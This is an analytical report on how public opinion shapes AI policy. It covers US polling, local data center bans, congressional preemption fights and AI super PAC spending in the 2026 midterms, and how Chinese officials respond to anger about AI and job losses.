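Many Americans want both AI safety and American leadership. In Change Research's March 2025 survey, a majority supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development, and a majority also wanted stricter rules at home. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported controls on exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries. That 11-point gap between the parties was the widest in the survey.

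These positions are consistent as long as export controls slow China enough for the United States to regulate its own companies and stay ahead. Some people who choose safety in a trade-off question may be counting on the controls, even when they are told that China could take the lead. They could change their minds if the controls failed.

Another way to avoid the choice is for countries to slow down together. Most Americans favor working with allies. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of friendly countries, 19% with a few close allies and 14% alone. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favor of coordinating with allies on standards and 26% against. But an agreement among allies would not slow China, and in the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of respondents and 66% of Democrats did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an international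 agreement to limit AI.

### What pollsters have yet to ask

The question about trust did not mention inspections. Someone who expects China to cheat might oppose any agreement, or might support one that let inspectors check Chinese data centers. None of these polls compared a verified agreement with a pause by the United States alone. Quinnipiac's question was only about AI companies in the United States, so some of the 47% who chose slowing down might choose stopping if Chinese companies had to stop too.

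The polls also can't show what Americans would want if China visibly overtook the United States. The nearest precedent is January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to RAND. Two months later, most voters in Change Research's survey preferred stricter rules at home. But DeepSeek had only narrowed the American lead, and Change Research published no comparable result from before the release. A Chinese lead in cyberweapons would probably alarm people more than a popular app did.

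Pollsters also haven't specified how long the delay would be. "More slowly" could mean that the next model arrives three months late or three years late, and a voter might accept the first but not the second. The United States leads at the frontier by a matter of months, so it might still be ahead after a three-month delay but almost certainly not after a three-year one.

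## How far has American opinion changed American policy?

American opinion has blocked more policies than it has created. Voters have stopped data centers in dozens of towns, and public hostility to the AI industry helped keep Congress from overriding state AI laws. Large majorities have supported specific AI rules in polls since at least March 2024, but Congress had passed no general AI safety law by early December 2026.

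### What the data center measures did

On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections, communities in 10 states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of the 41, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) cites an early count by the election website Ballotpedia in which voters backed a ban or a pause in 38, with more than 70% support in 28 of those.

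Ohio had 21 of the measures. Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua approved outright bans, while Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Twenty-five megawatts would run roughly 18,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling. That is less than a quarter of the estimated capacity of China's Horinger campus, so a town with this limit can still host an ordinary data center but not a leading AI one.

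Some of the other measures were much weaker. Several of the seven Illinois measures, and the one in New Jersey, were advisory questions that bind nobody, and a Wisconsin community required voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. These are exceptions to the claim by Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, that wherever the industry lost, voters either banned construction or halted every planned facility. The industry's one victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

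The country's first referendum against data centers took place only that April, in Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb with a data center project that Trump supported. Restrictions won by about two to one (Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports that communities turned to ballot measures after Maine's governor vetoed a temporary statewide ban. Mahoney found that more than half of the November measures began as citizen initiatives, which let residents force a vote even where their elected officials wanted the project.

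### Bills, water and pollution

Opponents talk mostly about the data centers themselves. A large data center can require new power lines and generating plants, and regulators often let a utility spread part of that cost across all its customers. Many data centers evaporate water to cool their chips, and some run gas turbines or diesel generators on site. An organizer in northern Florida told Mahoney that residents almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when asked about their problems. In Memphis, Black-led groups had already spent years fighting pollution from Elon Musk's xAI facility.

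Electricity prices had begun to change election results before 2026. In 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Democrats won a third seat in November 2026 and took control of the commission for the first time since 1996. In Texas, Democrats attacked a sales tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state $3.3 billion.

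Opposition to data centers crosses party lines. About 71% of adults told Gallup they opposed them in their area (McDowell News' *Data center politics*), and Kump reports that about three in four voters in the AP's survey of the November electorate opposed one in their community. The founder of Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of that state's measures, says at least 65% of its volunteers are longtime Republicans.

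These votes are poor evidence of demand for AI safety rules. A town can ban data centers and keep using chatbots that run somewhere else. Residents live with the noise and higher bills while most of the benefits go to people elsewhere, so they give up little with a ban beyond some tax revenue and a few jobs. Fear of AI probably added to the hostility, but nobody has measured how much.

### Fewer data centers, or the same number elsewhere?

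So far, local bans on data centers have barely reduced the country's computing capacity. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports an October estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which audited projects one by one. About 21 gigawatts of planned capacity lay in areas with moratoriums (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor), but only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to face delays. Those three projects equal about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the firm expected to come online in the United States in 2027. Most moratoriums did not cover the project's site, came after the developer had its permits, or were due to expire before the developer needed the next permit.

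Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security company, found that local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*. That count includes opposition of every kind, whereas the SemiAnalysis audit covered only moratoriums. A blocked proposal doesn't reduce national capacity if the developer builds elsewhere, or if the project was unlikely to go ahead anyway.

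However, local bans are spreading quickly. Communities passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). State governments can disrupt the industry's plans far more than towns can, because a project may need state permits wherever in the state it is built. New York's governor paused environmental permits for larger facilities, which delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity.

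Texas is the most important case. In 2025 Greg Abbott, then its Republican governor, was calling the state the epicenter of AI development. In August 2026 he ordered an audit of projects waiting to connect to the grid, and in September the state's environmental agency froze permits. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes protections for communities and household bills. Just before the election, Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) calculated in the SemiAnalysis study *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that the freeze could last between eight months and a year under her plan.

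That would matter little in 2027, since developers are already building about three-quarters of the capacity due that year in the top 20 states. It could matter in 2028. Barkin and colleagues forecast 62.2 gigawatts of American additions for 2028, most of it not yet under construction and close to 30% of it in Texas. If a freeze pushed all of the Texas capacity into 2029, the country would still add about 44 gigawatts, more than in 2027. They also estimated that about 30 gigawatts of the 2028 total was in states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause. Losing all of that would cut the year's additions to about 32 gigawatts, but the actual delay would depend on how long a pause lasted and which permits each project still needed. Candidates who wanted a pause won in at least Texas, Georgia and Maine.

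Kump cites a much larger estimate from Cleanview, a market intelligence firm, that the Texas pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts. That is more than SemiAnalysis expects the whole country to add in 2028. But Cleanview's estimate includes all the capacity developers have planned, and much of what they plan is never built.

Some projects will move to places where residents have less say. A 2025 West Virginia law exempts certified data centers from local zoning and noise rules. In Boulder City, Nevada, the planning commission voted 6 to 1 in May against advancing a data center on city land. A month later the federal Bureau of Land Management approved one on public land nearby, and the developer withdrew its application to the city. The bureau is considering at least 35 applications related to data centers in six Western states. Moving takes time, so a project that relocates may still open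 later than planned. The effect on the race with China depends on how long these delays last.

### The fight over preemption

The main dispute in Washington has been whether the federal government should override state AI laws. Congress has not acted, but states have. California enacted a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. AI companies complain that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, while many supporters of state laws suspect the companies would prefer no rules at all.

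In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition for receiving certain federal money. Governors and attorneys general from both parties objected, as did child safety groups. On July 1, after a compromise between two Republican senators collapsed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

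Senators opposed preemption less strongly than the vote suggests. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly failed. Public opinion on AI may also have mattered less than the states' wish to keep their powers. Still, supporters had a Republican majority and a budget bill certain to pass in some form, and they could not keep the provision in the bill.

Trump tried another route in December 2025 by issuing an executive order. The order could not repeal state laws, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and limit some broadband funding for the states that had them. Finally, he asked aides to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules but leave states their powers over child safety and most of their powers over data centers.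 Local voters used those powers over data centers in November 2026.

### The federal bills of 2026

By 2026 the main proposals in Congress offered a compromise that combined preemption of state laws with safety rules. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That would suspend state rules on frontier development but appears to leave states more room to regulate how employers and landlords use AI.

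One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also require audits of the leading companies twice a year. According to the same article, House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it.

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger version in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would create a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. It too would override state AI laws. By then members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development.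 Here are five bills to watch*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had meanwhile written its own bill, and Politico published the confidential draft on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill in Congress because model evaluators would not need a license and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

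In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their labs. The government could block risky training runs, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation to protect established companies from competitors.

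None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The administration relies on voluntary measures that companies agreed to in the fall, even though most Americans prefer mandatory rules. Congress can pass a popular AI law when few people object. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including fakes made with AI, passed the House 409 to 2. But it places few burdens on frontier model developers and doesn't address preemption.

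### What AI money bought in the midterms

Campaign money from the AI industry is the most obvious explanation for the lack of a federal law. Most of it went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

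The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman together gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave it $1 million and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections.

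Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, Fairshake spent heavily against the industry's critics and for its supporters in both parties. Congress then passed a major law the industry wanted, on digital coins that track the dollar, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website.

The AI networks' largest fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future set out to make an example of Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. The table shows this race and four closely watched November contests, with amounts from Sataua.

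| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Public First: about $15 million for Bores; Leading the Future: $8.1 million against | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R); Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
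| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending in New York at $21.3 million, while Fortune (2026) counts $19 million from several pro-safety groups for Bores alone.

Bores's defeat was not a defeat for AI regulation, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised after winning to pursue Bores's agenda. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that the attacks helped Bores, who had been polling in single digits before they began and came within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin's group favors regulation, and the $15 million or more spent in support of Bores explains his rise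 at least as well.

After New York, the networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. This strategy produces high win rates, but they mean little. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was favored in 2026, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

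In South Carolina, Democrat Annie Andrews turned the spending against Graham with the nickname "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown similarly called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers", and won. But Democrats took control of Congress that night, and most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats. It probably helped some of them, but its effect in a single race cannot be separated from that of prices or Trump's unpopularity.

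A super PAC can also influence legislators it never runs advertisements against, if they fear that it might, so election losses don't prove that its money had no effect. In June, when members of Congress were deciding whether to support a strict bill, Leading the Future still had a lot of money to spend. It finished the campaign with just over $20 million, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the threat of spending was holding back regulation, that threat should now be weaker.

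Money can't be the whole explanation, because Congress has not passed what the industry wanted most, a national standard that overrides state laws. That standard is Leading the Future's main goal.

### Low salience and no party owner

Most voters were more concerned about other issues. Ruddock lists the price of groceries and gas, corruption and the conduct of immigration agents as urgent concerns in November, and acknowledges that a single issue rarely decides a statewide campaign. Data centers became more prominent because candidates could connect them to the cost of living, as Abdul El-Sayed did in winning Michigan's Senate race. Audits of frontier models are much harder to connect to household budgets.

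Few voters will remember at the next election that their senator opposed a safety bill, but the companies it would regulate certainly will.

Neither party has made AI its own issue. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle it. Parties usually campaign hardest on issues where voters already prefer them, so both have less reason to campaign on AI. Alliances over AI don't closely follow party lines. In the Florida race in the table, the network that wants stricter rules backed the Republican, and the one that wants lighter rules backed the Democrat.

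This could change quickly, and may already be changing over data centers. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes Trump defending the industry as opposition grew. Yet among the 20 nominees for governor in 10 states that Barkin and colleagues studied, nine wanted a pause on construction and the other 11 wanted conditions, with the parties about evenly split. Candidates in both parties had evidently decided that they could not support construction unconditionally.

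### The China argument in Washington

AI companies and the President both argue that regulation would help China. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and warned that China was catching up. In his December order, Trump said that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win.

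The argument about China failed its clearest test in July 2025, when senators removed the moratorium on state laws. DeepSeek's chatbot had alarmed Washington less than six months earlier, so warnings about China should have been especially persuasive. The public is not firmly on the industry's side either. Half of the respondents to the 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project still supported limits on AI after hearing a warning about China.

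The argument that regulation would help China overtake the United States is probably more effective against a new federal law than for preemption. Supporters of preemption had to persuade a majority of Congress, while opponents of a strict safety bill need only the President or 41 senators to stop it, and Trump already accepts the argument. Legislators also have some reason to accept it, because a rule that slows American frontier companies does not bind Chinese ones. But it is a much weaker objection to rules that would cause little delay, such as a requirement to publish test results.

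### When do majorities get their way?

Popular proposals often fail in Washington. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes in federal policy and checked whether each change happened within four years. Changes with narrow majority support happened about 30% of the time, and changes with about 80% support happened only about 43% of the time.

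Maryland's Program for Public Consultation first found large majorities in favor of AI rules in March 2024. Gilens and Page's standard allows four years after a poll for policy to change, so Congress has until March 2028. Its failure to act by December 2026 does not yet show that it is treating AI differently from other issues.

The study by Gilens and Page is famous for finding that the views of people with middle incomes had almost no effect on policy, after accounting for the views of affluent people (those at the 90th percentile of income) and the positions of organized interest groups. Raising support among the affluent from 20% to 80% increased a proposal's chance of adoption from about 18% to 45%.

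Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (Peter Enns, 2015) argued that policy would therefore be close to what the middle class wanted even if politicians listened only to the rich. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Gilens and Page answer that ordinary citizens who get what they want because richer people also want it are just lucky, and have no power of their own.

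This dispute matters less for AI than it might seem, because better-off Americans also appear to want regulation. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, college graduates were more likely than others to say the government was not doing enough. If politicians were just following affluent voters, Congress would have done more to regulate AI by now. Interest groups are a more plausible obstacle, but the AI industry is divided. Anthropic has asked for some of the rules that Leading the Future's donors oppose.

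Gilens and Page also found a strong bias toward the status quo, which helps whichever side wants to block a change. A bill must get through committees and both chambers, and it usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the President's signature. This bias has kept Congress from passing safety rules and from preempting state laws. Combining safety rules and preemption in one bill was meant to overcome it, but may have made passage harder, since opponents of either half can vote against the whole bill.

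Local ballot measures avoid most of these obstacles. Residents can often put a question on the ballot themselves, and a simple majority decides it. But *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, compared opinion and policy on 39 issues in all 50 states and found that state policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. States were more responsive on salient issues, which fits the difference between data centers and model audits.

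The midterms will not remove the obstacles to a federal AI safety law. Any bill the current Congress leaves unfinished will expire in early January 2027 and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

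## How does public anger reach a government without competitive elections?

Chinese citizens can't vote the Communist Party out of power, but officials watch public complaints closely because they fear protests. Officials have made a few narrow concessions in response to anger about AI and jobs. They have also told people not to worry and removed some online posts.

### Why officials pay attention

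The Chinese Communist Party depends partly on performance legitimacy, public acceptance earned by delivering growth, jobs and order. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a tacit bargain in which people accept one-party rule in exchange for rising living standards. Someone who loses a job to software may feel that the government has broken that bargain. One unhappy worker doesn't threaten the party, but a strike or street protest can show thousands of others that people share their anger.

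To prevent protests, leaders need to know what people are angry about. That is difficult without a free press, because local officials have little reason to report their own failures. Complaints from citizens provide some of this information. According to *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule* (Distelhorst and Hou, 2017), 98% of China's prefectures, the level of government below the province, had an online "Mayor's Mailbox" by 2014. Many counties, one level further down, run similar forums. *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (Chen, Pan and Xu, 2016) explains that a county government office answers each message or forwards it to the responsible department, and typically sends regular summaries to the county's chief executive and party secretary.

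The Chinese government also learns about public anger from social media. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that a government that censors so tightly also becomes very aware of what makes people angry or afraid (Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*).

Local officials' promotions depend on superiors, who reward economic growth but don't want unrest. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* cites the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who found that local governments have to both attract business and enforce the central government's labor laws. An official in that position may well ignore a complaint until it threatens to become a protest or reach a superior.

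Once officials decide to act, they can make concessions, use propaganda to change people's minds, or censor the discussion. They often combine the three. Concessions are easiest when a company pays for them. Propaganda costs little but doesn't replace lost jobs. Censorship can stop anger from spreading, but it also makes it harder for leaders to see how many people are angry.

### What happens when citizens write to officials

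To test what makes officials respond, Chen and colleagues posted a request for help on 2,103 county government forums. The fictional writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs and that he was supporting a sick mother and a son in school. A residential committee had told him that he didn't qualify for *dibao*, China's minimum income payment.

Some counties, chosen at random, received only this request. The others received the same letter with one of three additions. In the first, the writer said that people around him had the same problem and that they would consider "what we can do together" if the county didn't help. In the second, he threatened to report the problem to higher-level officials. In the third, he said he was a loyal, long-standing party member.

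| Addition to the letter | Counties that replied |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% |
| Threat to report to superiors | 40% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% |

The margin of error on each difference from the first row is about 6 points, so both threats increased replies, but the claim of loyalty may have had no effect. The hint of collective action also raised the share of counties that replied publicly from 21% to more than 31%. Because the letters differed only in the added sentences, the extra replies must have come from the threats and not from the writer's need. But the officials gave only information, so the experiment doesn't show that a threat would have won the family any money or changed a policy.

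Officials also answer many people who pose no threat. Distelhorst and Hou sent 1,225 requests to prefectural governments in 2012 and 2013, asking about welfare, the minimum wage and business rules, and 43% received a helpful answer. Migrant workers and university graduates got helpful answers at about the same rate. Governments were more likely to help in places with more labor protests, although that is only a correlation. Distelhorst and Hou argue that officials answer harmless questions because people who never get a reply stop writing, and the government loses a source of information.

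### Do Chinese officials answer more often than American ones?

Scanlon argues that fear of collective action makes Chinese officials responsive. As evidence, she cites another experiment, in which local governments answered 36% of queries in China and 22% in the United States. She attributes it to researchers at UCLA and Hong Kong University, but the figures come from *Street-level responsiveness of city governments in China, Germany, and the United States* (2023), by Köhler, Matsusaka and Wu, who worked at the University of Siegen, the University of Southern California and the University of Hong Kong.

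The figures are accurate but weak evidence for her argument. Köhler and colleagues asked more than 6,000 mayors' offices how to start a business. They chose the subject partly because it wasn't political, so the experiment didn't test how officials handle grievances. German cities answered 37% of the requests, about the same as Chinese ones, so the low American rate is not typical of democracies. City size doesn't explain the low American rate, because the German cities in the study were slightly smaller on average than the American ones.

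The American rate is also not directly comparable because, after few American cities replied to the first message, the researchers sent it again a week later to those that had not answered. The rate was 15.8% after the first week and 22.9% in the end. It would probably have been lower with only one message, so the second message, if anything, made the gap with China look smaller.

American response rates also depend heavily on the question and on who receives it. In earlier studies that Distelhorst and Hou collected, 78% of American election officials answered questions about voter identification, but only 19% of state legislators explained their position on immigration. The experiment with the threats is much better evidence that fear of collective action affects Chinese officials.

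### The delivery riders

An online outcry helped shape China's rules on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into the working conditions of food delivery riders, who had to break traffic rules to meet the short delivery times set by the platforms' algorithms. According to Stephen G., the article caused public outrage, state media criticized the platforms, and regulators responded with two sets of rules in the summer of 2021.

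The first set directed platforms to use a "moderate" algorithm with looser time limits and to ensure riders earned at least the minimum wage. The second required companies to file details of their algorithms with the government. It was part of broader rules on recommendation algorithms, which determine what users see on an app. Sheehan, who has traced the history of these rules, credits a viral magazine story with shaping China's first AI regulation and says online debates about face-swapping apps first drew the party's attention to deepfakes.

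The article appeared around the time Beijing began a wide crackdown on its largest internet companies, including Alibaba, in late 2020. The government would probably have regulated their algorithms anyway, so public anger more plausibly explains why the rules dealt with delivery times and riders' pay than why they were written. The concession also cost the government little, since the platforms had to pay for it.

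### The Wuhan robotaxis

In 2022 the city of Wuhan allowed Baidu, the search engine company, to run driverless taxis. By the summer of 2024 hundreds of them were on the streets under the name Apollo Go. Baidu subsidized the fares heavily. Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China* reports that a 10-kilometer trip cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car.

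In late June a Wuhan taxi company published a letter of protest. Fortune's *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024) quotes its complaint that technology "makes the lower class hungry" and reports that the company wanted more limits on where robotaxis could drive. According to Sheehan, more of the letter was about ride-hailing apps, which had been putting pressure on taxi drivers for years, but the passages on robotaxis caused the argument online. Scanlon describes a petition by taxi drivers, but the letter came from a company, which was protecting its profits as well as its drivers.

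On July 7 one of Baidu's Apollo Go cars hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. The pedestrian had crossed against the light, and most social media comments supported Baidu, according to a *Shanghai Daily* post cited in ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*. But videos of the accident turned a local dispute into a national one, and the discussion soon moved to jobs. Hashtags such as "Are driverless cars stealing taxi drivers' livelihoods?" topped social media searches, according to a Reuters article in the Inquirer. Many people had taken up ride-hailing after losing other work, and China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers, up from 4.4 million two years earlier.

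Wuhan's transport bureau tried to calm people down by telling Chinese media that the taxi industry was "relatively stable" and that Apollo Go had 400 cars in the city, not the 1,000 that many people online claimed. The national government said nothing publicly, at least in the first weeks (MLex, *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan*, 2024).

The robotaxis can't have taken much work from drivers by then. Local authorities said that each one completed up to 20 trips a day, while a ride-hailing driver averaged 13.2. So 400 robotaxis could do the work of about 600 drivers, in a city with 24,000 taxi drivers and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars. Drivers had more reason to worry about the future. Fortune reported that there were more than 500 robotaxis by August and that Baidu planned to add 1,000 by the end of the year, for a total that could do the work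 of about 2,300 drivers.

Sheehan also heard an unconfirmed report that taxi drivers had paralyzed the service with a kind of strike, repeatedly ordering robotaxis and canceling at the last minute. He searched for a record of it and found none. He suggests it may have been a rumor or a misunderstanding, or that censors may have removed every mention, though he notes that they are rarely so thorough. A strike would help explain why officials took the dispute so seriously, but without a second source it's safer to assume the strike didn't happen.

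Regulators then stopped approving new robotaxis for several months. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that they did so in late 2024 "to calm public sentiment" and resumed in early 2025, but it doesn't say who gave that reason. Scanlon dates the freeze only to the second half of 2024 and says it kept Baidu from expanding into more cities. The robotaxis already in Wuhan kept running. By April 2026 Apollo Go operated in more than a dozen cities, so the drivers had gained little more than a delay.

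A second freeze began that month and had a different cause. Regulators ordered safety reviews after more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan on March 31, stranding passengers. They have since resumed issuing permits in some cities (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*). This freeze was not a concession to drivers, even if worries about jobs made it easier to justify.

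The government may have made a quieter concession in food delivery. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest delivery platform, had limited its use of autonomous vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. This is one person's account, and Meituan may also have had commercial reasons.

### What policy insiders worry about

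Sheehan twice asked roughly a dozen influential people in Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks by how much each worried them for the coming decade. AI's effect on jobs ranked sixth in early 2024, before the Wuhan dispute, and second in early 2026, when it was virtually tied with misinformation and far ahead of the other five.

Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific. The participants were not a random sample, and they may not have given their real views. He doesn't say whether the same people took part both times. A ranking shows only relative concern, so jobs could have moved up partly because other risks began to seem less urgent.

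Official documents changed in the same direction, which makes the result more believable. A 2024 national framework on AI safety said vaguely that AI was changing "traditional views on employment". The September 2025 version warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

Several insiders told Sheehan independently that the Wuhan dispute had contributed to the change. He finds this odd because the dispute was so small, but points out that wages and hiring had already been weak since the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022. Before then, decades of growth had led officials to expect that people who lost their jobs would eventually find better ones. The dispute may have mattered because it was an early sign that people no longer believed this.

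### Telling people not to panic

State media have mostly tried to reassure people. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) reports that some outlets compared fears for taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In March 2026, a commentary in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, argued that AI was not stealing people's livelihoods and recommended lifelong learning. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) reports that the paper has since promoted data labeling, AI video generation and the training of industrial robots as new sources of work.

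Some of this advice is for companies. After the rush to install the AI agent OpenClaw, *Science and Technology Daily* published a commentary that Sheehan translates as "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". It urged technology companies not to exaggerate what AI can do and online platforms to stop telling people they would fall behind without it. The government wants people to adopt AI, but advertising that frightens them into using it also makes them more anxious about their jobs.

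In June 2026, however, *Workers' Daily*, which belongs to the official trade union federation, warned that AI could displace 70 million jobs and called for worker protections and oversight of algorithms (Stanciuc (2026), in *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*). Officials can evidently debate the problem in print, but workers have fewer ways to press them on it because China doesn't allow independent unions.

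There is little evidence that censors remove posts about AI and jobs. The New York Times reports that they removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, but gives no example of a deleted post about job losses. In Wuhan, hashtags about drivers' livelihoods topped the search rankings, so censors evidently tolerated that debate for a while. They may be stricter with anyone who tries to organize a protest, but this is hard to confirm because successful censorship leaves little evidence. On the government's own forums, most messages need approval before they appear. Chen and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of county forums published a new post immediately.

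### Would Beijing have acted anyway?

China's leaders have strong economic reasons to worry about AI and jobs whatever people say online, so public opinion may have little to do with their response. Unemployed people spend less, and the economy already suffers from weak consumer spending and a long property crisis. Youth unemployment reached 18.9% in August 2025, the highest since the government changed how it calculates the rate. Sheehan relays a rumor that He Lifeng, a vice premier who used to run China's main economic planning agency, became worried about AI's effect on employment and commissioned a study. If that is true, at least one powerful official may have wanted action without any pressure from the public.

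The timing also somewhat supports this view. The main policy documents on AI and jobs began to appear in the second half of 2025, a year after the Wuhan dispute but around the time youth unemployment peaked.

Fear of angry drivers explains the first robotaxi freeze much better than economic concerns do. A few hundred cars could not have noticeably affected employment even in Wuhan, so an economic planner would have had little reason to stop them. Safety is another possible explanation, since the freeze followed a collision, but the injury was minor and the pedestrian was at fault. The experiment on county forums also suggests that opinion matters in itself, because a hint of protest changed what officials did when the economic problem was the same. However, that experiment was about welfare, and it tested county officials, not the leaders who set AI policy.

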